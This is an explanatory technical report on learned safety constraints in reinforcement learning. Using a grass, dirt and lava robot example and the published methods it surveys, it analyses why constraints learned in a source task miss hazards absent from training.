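# What learned safety constraints miss when a hazard was absent from training

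## Learned safety constraints, source tasks and target tasks

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A safety constraint limits what the agent may do while pursuing that reward. For example, a delivery robot should reach the door quickly, but not by going through the flower bed. Engineers can write some constraints by hand, such as the maximum force in a robot arm's joints. Others are hard to express as a formula, so researchers have built methods for agents to learn them from data.

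The *source task* is the task in which the agent learns the constraint, often in a simulator or a laboratory. The *target task* is the one in which the agent later relies on that constraint, and the two tasks are seldom identical. A *missing hazard* is a danger in the target task that never appeared in the source task. The agent may run into it even while obeying everything it learned.

### Markov decision processes, with and without constraints

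Researchers usually model an agent's task as a Markov decision process. Its *states* are the situations the agent can be in; for a robot on a map of tiles, the state is the tile it is on. Its *actions* are the agent's options in each state, such as moving to a neighbouring tile. *Transitions* give the probability of each next state after an action, since a robot that steers north on loose gravel may sometimes slide east. The *reward* is a number the agent receives at each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

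A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and the *return* is the total reward the agent collects, often with later rewards counting for slightly less. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return. The model doesn't specify where the reward function comes from, as Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues point out in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), so someone has to supply it.

A constrained Markov decision process adds a second number to each step, the *cost*, and a *threshold* that the expected total cost must not exceed. In the notation of Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, the agent's problem is to

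maximise E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ] subject to E[ Σ γᵗ cₜ ] ≤ d

where rₜ and cₜ are the reward and the cost at step t, d is the threshold, E is the average over everything that chance might do, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks the weight of later steps. Any policy that keeps its expected cost within d counts as safe, and the agent wants the best-paid of the safe policies. A task can also have several cost functions with a threshold each, as *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) sets out.

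Whether a constraint permits accidents depends on the threshold d. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, call a constraint *hard* if d equals the lowest possible cost (usually zero) and *soft* if it is higher. A soft constraint allows accidents if they are rare enough. For example, if an accident costs 100 and d is 1, a policy that causes an accident in one run out of 200 passes, because its expected cost is 0.5. *SB-TRPO* (2025), a paper on training agents under hard constraints, objects that positive thresholds explicitly permit some unsafe behavior, and sets d to zero. Since costs are never negative, an expected cost of zero rules out accidents, at least in theory.

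Most algorithms solve the problem by maximising the expected return minus λ times the amount by which the expected cost exceeds d. They adjust the penalty weight λ during training, raising it while the expected cost is above d and lowering it, though never below zero, when the expected cost is below d. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats this as the typical approach.

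Keeping the cost separate from the reward, instead of merging them, lets the agent combine a cost function learned in one task with the reward of another.

### Three ways of learning a constraint

A *safety critic* is a learned function that predicts how likely an action is to lead to a failure. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) trains one from labelled failures, because the conditions leading up to a catastrophe are hard to specify, while the catastrophe itself, such as a robot falling over or a hand dropping an object, is easy to recognise. The agent first practises in an environment that tolerates failures, where an indicator labels failure states 1 and all other states 0. The critic, a neural network, learns to output 1 for a failure state, and otherwise a slightly discounted copy of its own estimate for the next step. Over many episodes, this carries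 the label back from a fall to the stumble before it, and then to the stride that caused the stumble. In the new task, the agent may not choose any action whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold. In simulated navigation, four-legged walking and manipulation with a five-fingered hand, these agents had substantially fewer accidents while learning new tasks than agents trained by standard methods. But the critic needs examples of failures to learn from, so practice has to cover a wide variety of states and actions, including unsafe ones.

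*Constraint inference* learns prohibitions from demonstrations of good behaviour. The agent knows the reward and watches a demonstrator who obeys an unknown constraint. If the demonstrator passes up available reward, a prohibition is the likely explanation. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) gives the example of a general model of cars that allows speeds of up to 500 km/h. On a particular road nobody drives faster than 100 km/h, because of a speed limit that the model lacks. The paper's method considers bans on states, actions and features (properties that many states may share), and picks the ban that makes the demonstrations most probable without ruling any of them out. Like most of this literature, it assumes the reward is known, because otherwise many pairings of reward and constraint would explain the same behaviour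 equally well. Even with a known reward, more than one constraint can fit the demonstrations. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) warns that the inferred constraint often forbids everything the demonstrator did not happen to do. The paper's method pools demonstrations from several tasks with different rewards but the same constraint, so that together they show a wider range of permitted behaviour.

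**From a designer.** A person can also write the reward or cost function, which is then the agent's only source for what to avoid. The person writes it with particular situations in mind. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe an engineer, Alice, who expects her robot to meet mostly grass lawns and dirt paths. She trains a perception system to recognise both and writes a reward for reaching the target quickly while staying off the grass where possible. In their formal version, a designer chooses from a set of candidate reward functions the one that will make the agent behave well *in a given model of the world*, so a terrain absent from that model has no influence on the choice. A designer can leave things out even in familiar surroundings. Kim and colleagues suggest this happens because people easily forget to mention a rule that any human helper would have understood without being told.

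### Why anyone moves a constraint from one task to another

A simulated robot can fall down the stairs thousands of times without hurting anyone. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe training mostly or entirely in simulation as the typical practice, and they contrast it with robots that work around people and should never injure anyone while exploring. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of a set of practice environments for such research, gives the ideal as a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having to experience them. Transferring a constraint from a source task to a target task is a way of getting near that ideal, since the accidents, or the demonstrations that avoid them, all belong to the source task and only the learned constraint carries over.

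Constraint inference learns from demonstrators who behave safely, but in practice it often still relies on behaviour that may be unsafe. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) divides the field into two main families. The first uses the mathematical conditions that an optimal path must satisfy. It needs few demonstrations but usually has to know the system's dynamics in advance. The second can handle unknown dynamics but often requires extensive exploration, during which the learner may break the constraint it is trying to find. Methods that learn from a fixed dataset avoid this exploration, but the leading one still needs recordings of policies that may have been unsafe. Zhang and colleagues replace those recordings with generated behaviour. They fit a dynamics model to the safe demonstrations, use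 it to generate nearby behaviour that would have earned more reward, and treat that behaviour as probably forbidden.

The other motive is reuse. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a kitchen robot should not break plates whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. Teaching it this separately for each chore would be wasteful. Yang and colleagues take reuse furthest. Their source task has costs but no reward for the target task. One agent learns there to move about safely and widely, then guides a second agent, which has to learn the target task without violating the constraint while learning.

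However, a learned constraint cannot always be reused safely in a different car. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) asked what constraint inference recovers when a driver steers through a forest without hitting any trees. The learned constraint covers the places where the trees stand and every other state from which a crash has become unavoidable, such as being a few metres from a trunk at high speed. Those states depend on the car, so the same constraint in a car with worse brakes will allow some approaches that end in the tree. This is already a failure of transfer, but a fairly mild one for this report's purposes, because the source task did at least contain trees.

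Yang and colleagues prove that any policy that is safe in the source task is also safe in the target task if the two tasks share the same actions, the target's threshold is no stricter than the source's, and the source preserves the dynamics relevant to safety. The proof relies mostly on the last condition. It matches every state of the target task to a state of the source task and requires each action to lead to the same expected cost in both. A hazard missing from the source task breaks this condition. If the robot treats a dangerous tile as the counterpart of a harmless one, the expected costs differ and the theorem no longer applies.

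### The running example: grass, dirt and lava

A toy case with two small maps is enough to study what a learned safety constraint misses when a hazard was absent from training. The terrain comes from a lava experiment by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. A robot loses one point per step, so shorter routes have higher returns. The source map has three routes to the goal.

| Map | Route | Return from travel | What is true of it |
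|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Over grass | -4 | Forbidden |
| Source | Dirt | -6 | The demonstrator always takes it |
| Source | Long dirt | -8 | Allowed, but slow |
| Target | Lava shortcut | -4 | Touching lava costs a further 100 |
| Target | Dirt | -6 | Safe |

The demonstrator always takes the dirt route, which scores -6, although the grass route would score two points higher. The demonstrator also never takes the long dirt route, but that needs no special explanation because that route is worse.

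Scobee and Sastry's method quantifies this. In their model, a demonstrator is more likely to take a route with a higher return, with probability proportional to e raised to the return. If nothing were forbidden, the demonstrator would take the grass route about 87 per cent of the time, the dirt route 12 per cent and the long dirt route under 2 per cent. If grass is banned, the dirt route's share rises to 88 per cent. Ten dirt routes in a row therefore have a probability of about one in two billion without the ban and 28 per cent with it. Dirt can't be banned, because the demonstrator walks on it. So the robot correctly concludes that it must keep off the grass.

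It could have reached the same conclusion in the other ways. A safety critic would learn the rule from practice runs in which stepping on grass counted as a failure, and a designer who thought of lawns and paths would write the rule down.

The robot now moves to the target map, which has no grass. It can take a shortcut across lava, with a travel return of -4, or a dirt route, with a return of -6. Touching lava carries a true penalty of 100, so the shortcut's full return is -104. The source map had no lava, so the demonstrator, critic and designer never had to deal with it, and the robot could not have learned there to avoid it. The robot brings only its reward for short routes and its ban on grass, so it will take the lava shortcut.

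## Why source data say nothing about a hazard that was absent

Neither more demonstrations on the source map nor a better algorithm would have kept the robot off the lava. Suppose two worlds share the source map, but lava destroys robots in one and is only red paint in the other. The source map has no lava, so the demonstrator takes the same routes in both worlds, and a robot practising there has the same accidents. Any record of the source task is therefore equally probable in both worlds. A learning method that derives its constraint from that record must learn the same constraint in both (or the same probability of each constraint, if it uses random numbers). Crossing the red patch is the right choice in the painted world but destroys the robot in the other. Avoiding it is safe in both, but needlessly loses two points in the painted world.

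This argument holds for every method that learns only from the source task, but which of the two robots a method produces depends on what the method does where it has no evidence. Constraint inference and safety critics differ a good deal in this respect.

### A ban that removes no routes

Written out in full, the model of Scobee and Sastry gives a route ξ with return R(ξ) the probability

P(ξ) = exp(R(ξ)) / Z

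where Z is the sum of exp(R) over all the routes that the constraints leave open. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula is exact only if every action has a certain outcome, as on the two toy maps.

A new ban closes some routes and takes their terms out of the sum. Z falls, and every route that stays open becomes more probable. So among the bans that leave every demonstration possible, the best explanation is the one that removes the most probability. The algorithm adds that ban, recalculates the probabilities and looks for the next best one. It stops once another ban would improve the fit by no more than a set threshold. (The measure of fit is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far predicted frequencies lie from observed ones.)

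On the source map, the grass route contributes exp(−4) = 0.018316 to Z, the dirt route exp(−6) = 0.002479 and the long dirt route exp(−8) = 0.000335.

| | No ban | Ban on grass | Ban on lava |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open routes | Grass, dirt, long dirt | Dirt, long dirt | Grass, dirt, long dirt |
| Z | 0.02113 | 0.00281 | 0.02113 |
| Probability of one dirt demonstration | 0.117 | 0.881 | 0.117 |
| Likelihood ratio against "no ban" after ten demonstrations | 1 | 5.7 × 10⁸ | 1 |

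The last column repeats the first because the two hypotheses are identical on this map. The method defines a ban on a feature as the set of all state-action pairs that have that feature. No pair on the source map has lava, so the ban on lava is the empty set. Adding it does not improve the fit at all, so the algorithm will never add it, however low the threshold.

The likelihood ratio also determines how the data change the robot's beliefs. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a hypothesis after seeing the data are the odds beforehand times the likelihood ratio. Suppose the robot initially gives each ban a 1 in 1,000 chance of being real. After ten demonstrations, the odds that the grass ban is real are about 570,000 to 1. The chance that the lava ban is real is still 1 in 1,000, and a million more demonstrations would not change it.

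The robot has learned nothing about whether lava should be banned or permitted. But the algorithm outputs only a list of bans, which starts out empty, and the robot plans as if everything missing from the list were permitted. Lava never gets onto the list, so the robot treats it as permitted.

### How tempting a hazard must be

The strength of the evidence for a ban depends on the probability q that the demonstrator would have run into the hazard without a ban. Each demonstration that avoids the hazard multiplies the odds of a ban by 1/(1 − q), so N demonstrations multiply them by (1 − q)⁻ᴺ. For grass, q is 0.867, and each demonstration raises the odds by a factor of 7.5. For a hazard with q = 0.01, it takes about 460 demonstrations to raise the odds a hundredfold. For lava, q is zero, so the odds stay the same regardless of the number of demonstrations.

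A hazard can therefore go unlearned even if the source task contains it. Scobee and Sastry tested their algorithm on a simulated nine-by-nine grid, with the start in the bottom left corner and the goal in the bottom right. From 100 demonstrations, it recovered several kinds of constraint but never the ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. An agent heading for the bottom right would hardly ever make that move even if it were allowed, so its absence from the demonstrations was little evidence of a ban. The omission is harmless with this goal, but the missing ban would be the most important one if somebody reused the learned constraints with a goal in the top left corner.

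In the same paper, researchers recorded people walking across an empty floor and learned a reward function from those walks. They then put an obstacle in the way and recorded 16 volunteers walking around it. The algorithm correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle of the floor, but it also inferred three forbidden squares that didn't exist. So the method can detect a hazard that was missing from the earlier data, provided someone has since walked around it.

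### Methods that don't use route probabilities

The method in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) uses no probability model. It takes a demonstrated path and searches for more efficient paths that obey all the known rules. The demonstrator would have preferred any of these, so each must break the unknown rule somewhere. The method then divides the possible situations into cells and labels each cell 0 for safe or 1 for unsafe. Every cell on a demonstrated path must get a 0, and each of the more efficient paths must contain at least one 1.

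In the running example, the cells could be types of terrain. The demonstrated route forces dirt to be 0, and the more efficient grass route then forces grass to be 1. If the engineer has also listed lava, it appears in none of these conditions, so the puzzle can be solved with lava labelled either 0 or 1. The paper acknowledges this kind of limit, guaranteeing only that the method recovers part of the true constraint and analysing which parts safe demonstrations can reveal.

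Neural networks complicate matters a little, because they give an answer for every input, including inputs they have never received. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, replace the list of bans with a network ζ whose output is near 1 for an allowed step and near 0 for a forbidden one. An agent practises in a simulator under the current constraint. The network's weights then move in the direction

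(average of ∇ log ζ over the expert's runs) − (average of ∇ log ζ over the agent's runs)

where ∇ stands for the gradient, the direction in which a small change of the weights raises log ζ fastest. The expert's steps gain in score and the agent's own steps lose, until the two averages match. If neither the expert nor the agent ever touches lava, lava contributes to neither average. The training objective has one more term, which pushes scores towards 1 so that the network forbids as little as possible. It too is a sum over those same runs. But all terrains share weights inside the network, so the push towards "allowed" may well carry over to lava.

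Anwar and colleagues illustrate their method with a cartoon of two bridges. In the real world, a lion occupies the lower, shorter bridge, but the simulator has no lion. The expert knows about the lion and takes the upper bridge, so the network learns that the lower one is off limits. The network can therefore learn to avoid a hazard that is missing from the simulator, as long as the hazard was present for the expert. If the lion had arrived after the expert's last crossing, the expert would have taken the lower bridge, and the network would have learned to allow it.

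### Constraints that never bind

Zhang and colleagues rely on the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which an optimal path must satisfy. These conditions lead to the same result in another way. Each constraint has the form c ≤ 0 and a multiplier λ ≥ 0, which measures how strongly the constraint affects the path. The product λ × c must be zero, so the multiplier can be positive only if c is zero, meaning the path reaches the limit.

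A one-dimensional example shows how this works. A robot on a straight track chooses where to stop. It would like to stop at position 5, and pays a penalty of (x − 5)² for stopping at x instead. Grass begins at 3, so x may not exceed 3. Some way further on, lava begins at 9, so x may not exceed 9 either. The robot stops at 3. At the best stopping place, the slope of the penalty and the pressure from the constraints have to cancel:

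2(x − 5) + λ_grass + λ_lava = 0

With x = 3, the first term is −4. The lava limit is 6 units away, so its multiplier is zero, and λ_grass must be 4. An observer who knows the robot's objective can conclude that some constraint stops it at 3. But the equation and the stopping place would be the same if the lava began at 7 or at 9,000, or did not exist.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that checking optimality conditions only on safe demonstrations provides little information about anything outside them. When they trained constraints for five simulated robots using these conditions alone, the learned constraint was too lax on four. For a four-legged robot with a speed limit, the true constraint allowed 77 per cent of the movements in a test set, while the learned one allowed 99 per cent. On four robots, the learned constraint was also little better than chance, or worse, at ranking safe states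 above unsafe ones.

Their remedy is the generated behaviour. The program produces it by randomly perturbing 24 consecutive expert actions and keeping the runs with a higher predicted return. This worked well for hazards that existed in the source task. On every robot, at least 92 per cent of the selected runs contained a real violation. But the generated runs alone led to constraints that rejected every movement in the test set, and a usable constraint required both ingredients.

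The generated runs don't help with a missing hazard, because they start from demonstrated states and the dynamics model has learned only from the demonstrations. If no demonstration includes lava, the model can't predict what lava would do to the robot.

### The weight that never changes

A safety critic learns from failures instead of good behaviour, so it might do better. In 2020, Srinivasan and colleagues ran an early and fairly favourable test of moving a critic between tasks. The agent practised on an easier version of each task and then learned a harder one. If the critic vetoed every action, the agent took the least risky one.

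In one task, the agent crossed a narrow bridge between two pits of lava and fell only 1 per cent of the time while learning. In another, a four-legged robot that had practised at 0.3 metres per second had to run at 0.4. It fell about 5 per cent of the time, about a third as often as an agent without a critic. In another version, the friction under the robot's feet rose by 25 per cent. A robot hand that had practised quarter turns of a cube had to turn it 50 per cent further. It dropped the cube less often than any of the alternatives, but the agent without a critic was better at turning it.

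These transfers are real but limited. The harder tasks differed from the practice tasks in speed, friction and the size of the turn, but the ways of failing stayed the same, and the lava pits had been there during practice. The paper's proof that risk stays below the threshold assumes that the practice data cover every state and action the agent will meet later. A new kind of terrain breaks this assumption, and Srinivasan and colleagues leave inputs outside the practice data to future work.

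What would such a critic make of lava? A very small critic is enough to see the mechanism. It has one input that is 1 on grass and 0 elsewhere, and another that is 1 on lava and 0 elsewhere. On dirt both are 0. The critic multiplies the inputs by weights, adds a constant b and squeezes the result into a probability:

risk = σ(b + w_grass · grass + w_lava · lava), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

In training, each weight changes in proportion to the critic's error times the weight's input. The lava input is 0 throughout the source task, so w_lava keeps its small random starting value, say 0.05. After training, b might be −4 and w_grass might be 8, which gives an estimated risk of 0.02 on dirt and 0.98 on grass. The estimated risk on lava is also 0.02. This is below the default threshold of 0.1 in Srinivasan and colleagues, so the robot may step onto the lava.

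The first layer of a deep network works the same way, because its weights multiply the inputs directly. Changing the training algorithm makes little difference. Adam, which the paper uses, adjusts the step size for each weight separately, but a weight whose gradient has always been zero does not change.

Many training set-ups add *weight decay*, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step so that only useful ones stay large. Training on the source data counteracts this shrinkage for the weights on grass, but not for w_lava. If w_lava shrinks by 0.01 per cent per step, about 1/22,000 of it is left after 100,000 steps. By then, the critic's estimate is effectively the same with or without lava on the tile.

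Whether the critic rates lava as safe depends on how the engineer encoded the terrain. If dirt has its own input, training might settle on a constant of 0, a weight of 4 for grass and a weight of −4 for dirt. The estimates for grass and dirt are the same as before, but on lava all the terms are 0, so the estimated risk is σ(0) = 0.5 and the robot keeps off. This critic has learned no more about lava than the other one, and the robot avoids lava only because of the encoding. Srinivasan and colleagues found similar pessimism in practice. Early in training, their critic expected most actions to fail and rejected many that were safe.

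A robot with a camera has no separate input for lava. The network receives lava as an unfamiliar mixture of familiar colours and textures, and its weights for those colours were trained on other things. Its estimate for lava could be high or low, and the source task provides no way to check it.

### Demonstrations from many tasks

Kim and colleagues state that if two constraints differ only in states the expert never visits, the demonstrations give no clear way to choose between them. In the running example, "keep off the grass" and "stay on the dirt" are two such constraints. Both rule out the grass route and allow the other two, so both have a likelihood ratio of 5.7 × 10⁸ after ten demonstrations. On the target map, which contains lava, the first constraint allows crossing the lava and the second forbids it.

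This adds a small qualification to the claim that belief about lava stays put. Suppose the robot considers just three hypotheses, "no constraint", "keep off the grass" and "stay on the dirt", and begins with a third of its belief on each. After the demonstrations "no constraint" is practically dead and the other two have half each. The robot's belief that lava is off limits has gone from a third to a half. But that movement comes entirely from the choice of hypotheses. The demonstrations counted against "no constraint", and it was a person who decided that one of the surviving hypotheses would cover lava. (Not being dirt and being grass always go together on the source map, and confounded features of this kind are also behind many cases of goal misgeneralization.)

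Kim and colleagues tested their remedy, pooling demonstrations from several tasks, on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot could pass through the walls but was penalized for doing so. The ten tasks had different starting points and goals. A constraint learned from a single task included walls that did not exist and would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Pooling the demonstrations from all ten tasks approximately recovered the real maze. Learning ten constraints separately and then combining them did not work.

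Task diversity helps, but only with things that at least one task contains. If none of the tasks has lava, each contributes a likelihood ratio of 1 for a lava ban, so the odds of one stay the same however many tasks there are. A single demonstration on the target map in which someone takes the dirt route around the lava would raise those odds by a factor of 8.4, and three such demonstrations would raise them by a factor of about 590.

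Neither of the paper's two theorems solves this problem. One gives conditions under which the experts' behaviour determines the constraint uniquely, up to scale. It needs as many sufficiently different experts as there are pairs of states and actions, and every expert must reach the constraint's limit. For a grid of 81 cells with eight moves, that is 648 experts. Even then, the theorem determines the constraint only on the states in the model, so if lava isn't one of them, the constraint has no value there. Kim and colleagues themselves consider unique recovery too strong a goal for realistic problems.

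Their other, more practical theorem guarantees that an agent using the learned constraint will be about as safe as the experts *on average* over tasks from the training distribution. The guarantee does not cover a target map from outside that distribution. Rare hazards are a problem even within it. If one task in a hundred contains lava, there is a 37 per cent chance that a hundred training tasks will contain none. The average may still look good, because 99 per cent of future tasks have no lava either.

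### Why inferred constraints can forbid too much

This seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues' warning that inferred constraints often forbid everything the demonstrator did not do. The demonstrator never walked on lava, so why doesn't the inferred constraint forbid it?

Constraint inference misses an absent hazard for the same reason it forbids too much. Kim and colleagues describe constraint inference as a game. One player looks for a policy with a high reward under the current constraint, and the other looks for a constraint that this policy violates as much as possible compared with the expert's. Training methods commonly reward the policy for some randomness, so it occasionally visits every reachable state. The constraint player gains by forbidding any of these states that the expert didn't visit, dangerous or not. But it gains nothing by forbidding a state that neither policy can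 reach, such as lava, which is absent from the source task.

The long dirt route is a good test case because it is harmless and the demonstrator never takes it. Once Scobee and Sastry's algorithm has banned grass, it predicts that the demonstrator will take the long route 12 per cent of the time, so ten demonstrations without it are unremarkable. But banning a tile that only the long route uses would raise the predicted share of the short dirt route from 88 to 100 per cent and improve the fit by 0.127. Scobee and Sastry used a stopping threshold of 0.1 in their experiments, after finding that lower thresholds led to more false bans. The algorithm would add this false ban at 0.1 but not at 0.2. They note that, with an unrestricted choice of constraints and no stopping rule, the best fit always comes from forbidding every state-action pair absent from the demonstrations.

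A constraint that forbids too much can be useless in a new task. Anwar and colleagues taught a simulated four-legged robot to stay out of one region of space, then gave the learned constraint to two other robots, one of them the same model with two legs disabled. Both reached expert-level performance. Constraints from two simpler methods also prevented every violation, but the robots using them earned less reward than a robot that ignored the constraint. The forbidden region was the same for all the robots, so the experiment tests whether a constraint is too broad for a new robot, but not whether it covers a new hazard.

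A designer can choose to treat everything outside the demonstrations as dangerous, as methods based on convex safe sets do. Without such a rule, a single learned constraint can both ban something harmless and permit something dangerous. With the threshold at 0.1, the constraint learned from the source map would ban a harmless stretch of dirt but not lava.

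## Kinds of missing hazard, and which ones an agent could notice

The robot can't learn about lava from the source task, but it does get new sensor readings on the target map. If lava produces readings unlike any in the source task, the robot could at least stop and treat the spot as unknown, but it has no reason to stop if the readings are the same as those for dirt.

Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, separate the state of the world, w, from the agent's observation of it, x. They write x = P(w), where P stands for the sensors and any processing of the data before it reaches the agent. The agent can notice a change in the world only if x changes. They also measure novelty against past experience, so the same lava can be new to one robot and familiar to another. *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations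 in General Environments* (2023) argues for defining novelty by the environment alone, because otherwise two agents can't face the same novelty unless they have identical histories. That makes sense for comparing agents, but a hazard is missing only relative to a particular source task, so here the definition has to include the agent's history.

### Hazards that look exactly like safe ground

Suppose the robot has a single terrain sensor, which reads 1 on grass and 0 on anything else, including dirt and lava. This is *aliasing*, where P turns two different states into the same observation. Any policy based on that observation must treat both states alike.

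The robot could cope with aliasing if it knew how common lava was. If a fraction p of the shortcuts that look like this one cross lava, the shortcut has an expected return of −4 − 100p, against −6 for the dirt route, so the robot should take the shortcut only if p is below 2 per cent. But a robot that estimates p from the source task will estimate it as zero.

An agent can't notice an aliased hazard before touching it. Memory sometimes helps, because two places that look alike now may have looked different on the way in, for example if one had a fence around it. In other cases the agent has nothing to remember, as in Boult and colleagues' example of an invisible pendulum that occasionally hits a pole the agent is trying to balance.

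An outsider with better sensors may be better at noticing missing hazards. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses outside feedback to find *blind spots*, situations in which the agent's learned behaviour is dangerous because training never showed the danger. It focuses on those that arise because the simulator's description of a state leaves out something that matters in the real world. In *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (2021), an observer instead infers from the agent's behaviour which features it does not observe and what it assumes about them. For example, the observer might infer that the agent can't perceive colour and is probably assuming that everything is green. The inference is less reliable if the agent makes errors in carrying out its actions. With 30 per cent noise in those actions, a version of the model that made no allowance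 for noise wrongly attributed the errors to extra blind spots.

### Hazards with an input that was always zero

If the robot has a separate lava input, as the small safety critic in the previous section did, that input is 0 throughout the source task and jumps to 1 at the edge of the lava.

The robot could easily notice this by storing the lowest and highest value of each input during the source task and raising an alarm when a reading falls outside that range. The alarm detects novelty, not danger, so an input for red paint would also set it off. It also misses new combinations of familiar values. For example, if a car has driven slowly on gravel and fast on asphalt, driving fast on gravel for the first time would not raise the alarm, because the speed and the surface are each within the stored range.

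A check for hazards that were absent from training has to run on the raw inputs. In the critic trained with weight decay, the weight on lava had shrunk to almost nothing, so a check on the network's internal activity would find nothing unusual.

Even an agent with the right sensor can end up with an aliased hazard, because its network can merge states that the raw input fully distinguishes. *A Study of State Aliasing in Structured Prediction with RNNs* (2019) describes a task in which recurrent networks (which carry a memory from step to step) came to represent two such states in the same way. This happened when the networks learned by policy gradients, that is, by directly adjusting the probabilities of their actions. Once the two internal representations were identical, the agent could no longer learn the best policy. Encouraging exploration helped, and agents that learned the values of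 actions avoided the problem.

### Hazards that were there but never in the way

The source map might have had lava in a far corner, away from every sensible route. This hazard was present, but it still goes unlearned because nobody had a reason to go near it.

Chou and colleagues prove a limit on how much of a dangerous region demonstrations can reveal, even when the region is in the demonstrator's way. If the demonstrator moves at most a distance Δx per step, an observer can only be certain about unsafe states within Δx of the region's edge. When the demonstrator rejects a shorter path that enters the region at a single point, the observer can conclude that this point is unsafe. A path that goes deeper has several points inside the region, and the observer can't tell which of them the demonstrator was avoiding. If the demonstrator moves continuously, the observer can only be certain about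 the boundary itself.

Demonstrations may not reveal even all of that outer shell. In one of their examples, a demonstrator walks around a U-shaped obstacle on a five-by-five grid. At the start, 2²⁵ (about 33.6 million) sets of unsafe cells are possible. Four demonstrations, and all the shorter paths the demonstrator rejected, narrow these to three. No further demonstration can decide between them, because no task has a shorter path that passes through only one of the two doubtful cells. A robot that must cross the shore of a lava lake to reach the middle doesn't need to learn that the middle is unsafe, but a drone that lands there does.

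A hazard of this kind is easy to overlook because it looks familiar. A delivery robot may pass a staircase behind a closed gate every day, until somebody leaves the gate open. Its camera has recorded those stairs hundreds of times, so an alarm for unfamiliar images stays off. The robot could notice the gap in its training only if it recorded actions as well as images, because the record would then show that nobody has ever driven onto the stairs.

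### Familiar objects under changed dynamics

An object that was harmless or manageable in the source task can become dangerous because the physics changed or the agent gained new abilities. For example, a robot with small wheels can't climb a kerb, so it never has to learn to stay off the road. After an upgrade to larger wheels, it can drive into traffic.

Constraint inference is particularly exposed to such changes because the learned constraint depends on the source dynamics, as in the forest example of Qadri and colleagues. They call the states where the crash has already happened the *failure set*, and the larger set that the algorithm learns, from which a crash is unavoidable, the *backward reachable tube*. They imagine two drivers, one who avoids only the trees and one who avoids the whole tube. Both drive identically, because any driver who enters the tube will hit a tree. Safe demonstrations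 therefore fit both constraints equally well.

They then show which of the two the algorithm picks in an idealised case. The learner begins without any constraint, and its randomness takes it to every state now and then. The expert also behaves somewhat randomly and visits every state outside the tube. The algorithm trains a classifier to tell the two apart, and the best possible classifier gives each state s the score

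c(s) = log( ρ_learner(s) / ρ_expert(s) )

where ρ is how often each of them visits s. The score is infinite exactly where the expert never goes, and that is the tube. Real experts don't visit every safe state, but pooling many tasks makes the assumption less unrealistic.

Qadri and colleagues tested this with the multi-task method of Kim and colleagues, using a simulated car, a round obstacle, and about 200 pairs of starting points and goals. They compared an agile car with a sluggish one that had much less control over its speed and steering. For both cars, the learned constraint resembled the tube that a numerical solver computed from the true dynamics, and the sluggish car's constraint was larger. The agile car's tube hardly extends beyond the obstacle. Agile robots are common in this literature, which may have made it easy to believe that the algorithm recovers the obstacle itself.

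A car heading straight for a tree at speed v, with brakes that slow it at a rate a, needs v²/(2a) metres to stop. At 10 metres per second, a car with good brakes (a = 5) needs 10 metres, and a car with brakes half as strong needs 20. The constraint learned from the car with good brakes permits being 15 metres from the tree at that speed, but the car with weak brakes is certain to crash from there. If the engineer uses the constraint as a filter that checks only the present state, the filter intervenes at 10 metres, and the car with weak brakes hits the tree at about 7 metres per second.

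Qadri and colleagues analyse a different use, in which the second car learns a new policy under its own dynamics and must obey the constraint at every future step. Such a policy brakes 20 metres away, because braking any later would end in a forbidden state. For this use, they find that transfer causes too much caution rather than missed danger, since a constraint learned from a sluggish car keeps an agile one away from states it could handle. But this result depends on the second car's policy fitting its actual brakes.

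Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025), in *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, drop that assumption. They build on the method of Yang and colleagues, in which a guide trained in the source task protects a student in the target task. Their guide trains under disturbances, so that it gets used to its actions not being carried out exactly. In the simplest version, the robot carries out (1 − α) × the guide's action + α × random noise. In another version, an adversary chooses the disturbance to try to increase the cost. In the target task, the student acts until the first cost occurs, and then the guide takes over.

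Their theorem assumes that the differences among the possible target dynamics are bounded, and that the target's cost threshold is no stricter than the source's. Then, for some distance δ, any guide that is safe under all dynamics within δ of the source's is also safe under all the possible target dynamics. Zubia and colleagues acknowledge that δ may be too large for any such guide to exist, and that a formula linking α to δ is available only in special cases. Like Yang and colleagues' theorem, theirs doesn't apply if a lava tile looks like dirt to the guide, however robust the guide is.

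In Zubia and colleagues' experiments, a simulated robot moved among hazards under 64 combinations of mass and friction, each ranging from half to one and a half times its source value. With one hazard and a cost limit of 5, a guide trained without noise had a cost of 805 in the worst combination, while one trained with α = 0.29 had a cost of 3. With five hazards and a limit of 8, the worst-case cost fell from 863 to 96, a large improvement but still unsafe. In the most crowded task, with eight hazards, eight movable vases and a limit of 25, the worst-case cost rose from 537 to 859. Zubia and colleagues warn that these figures come from a single batch of guides and can't establish which noise level is best.

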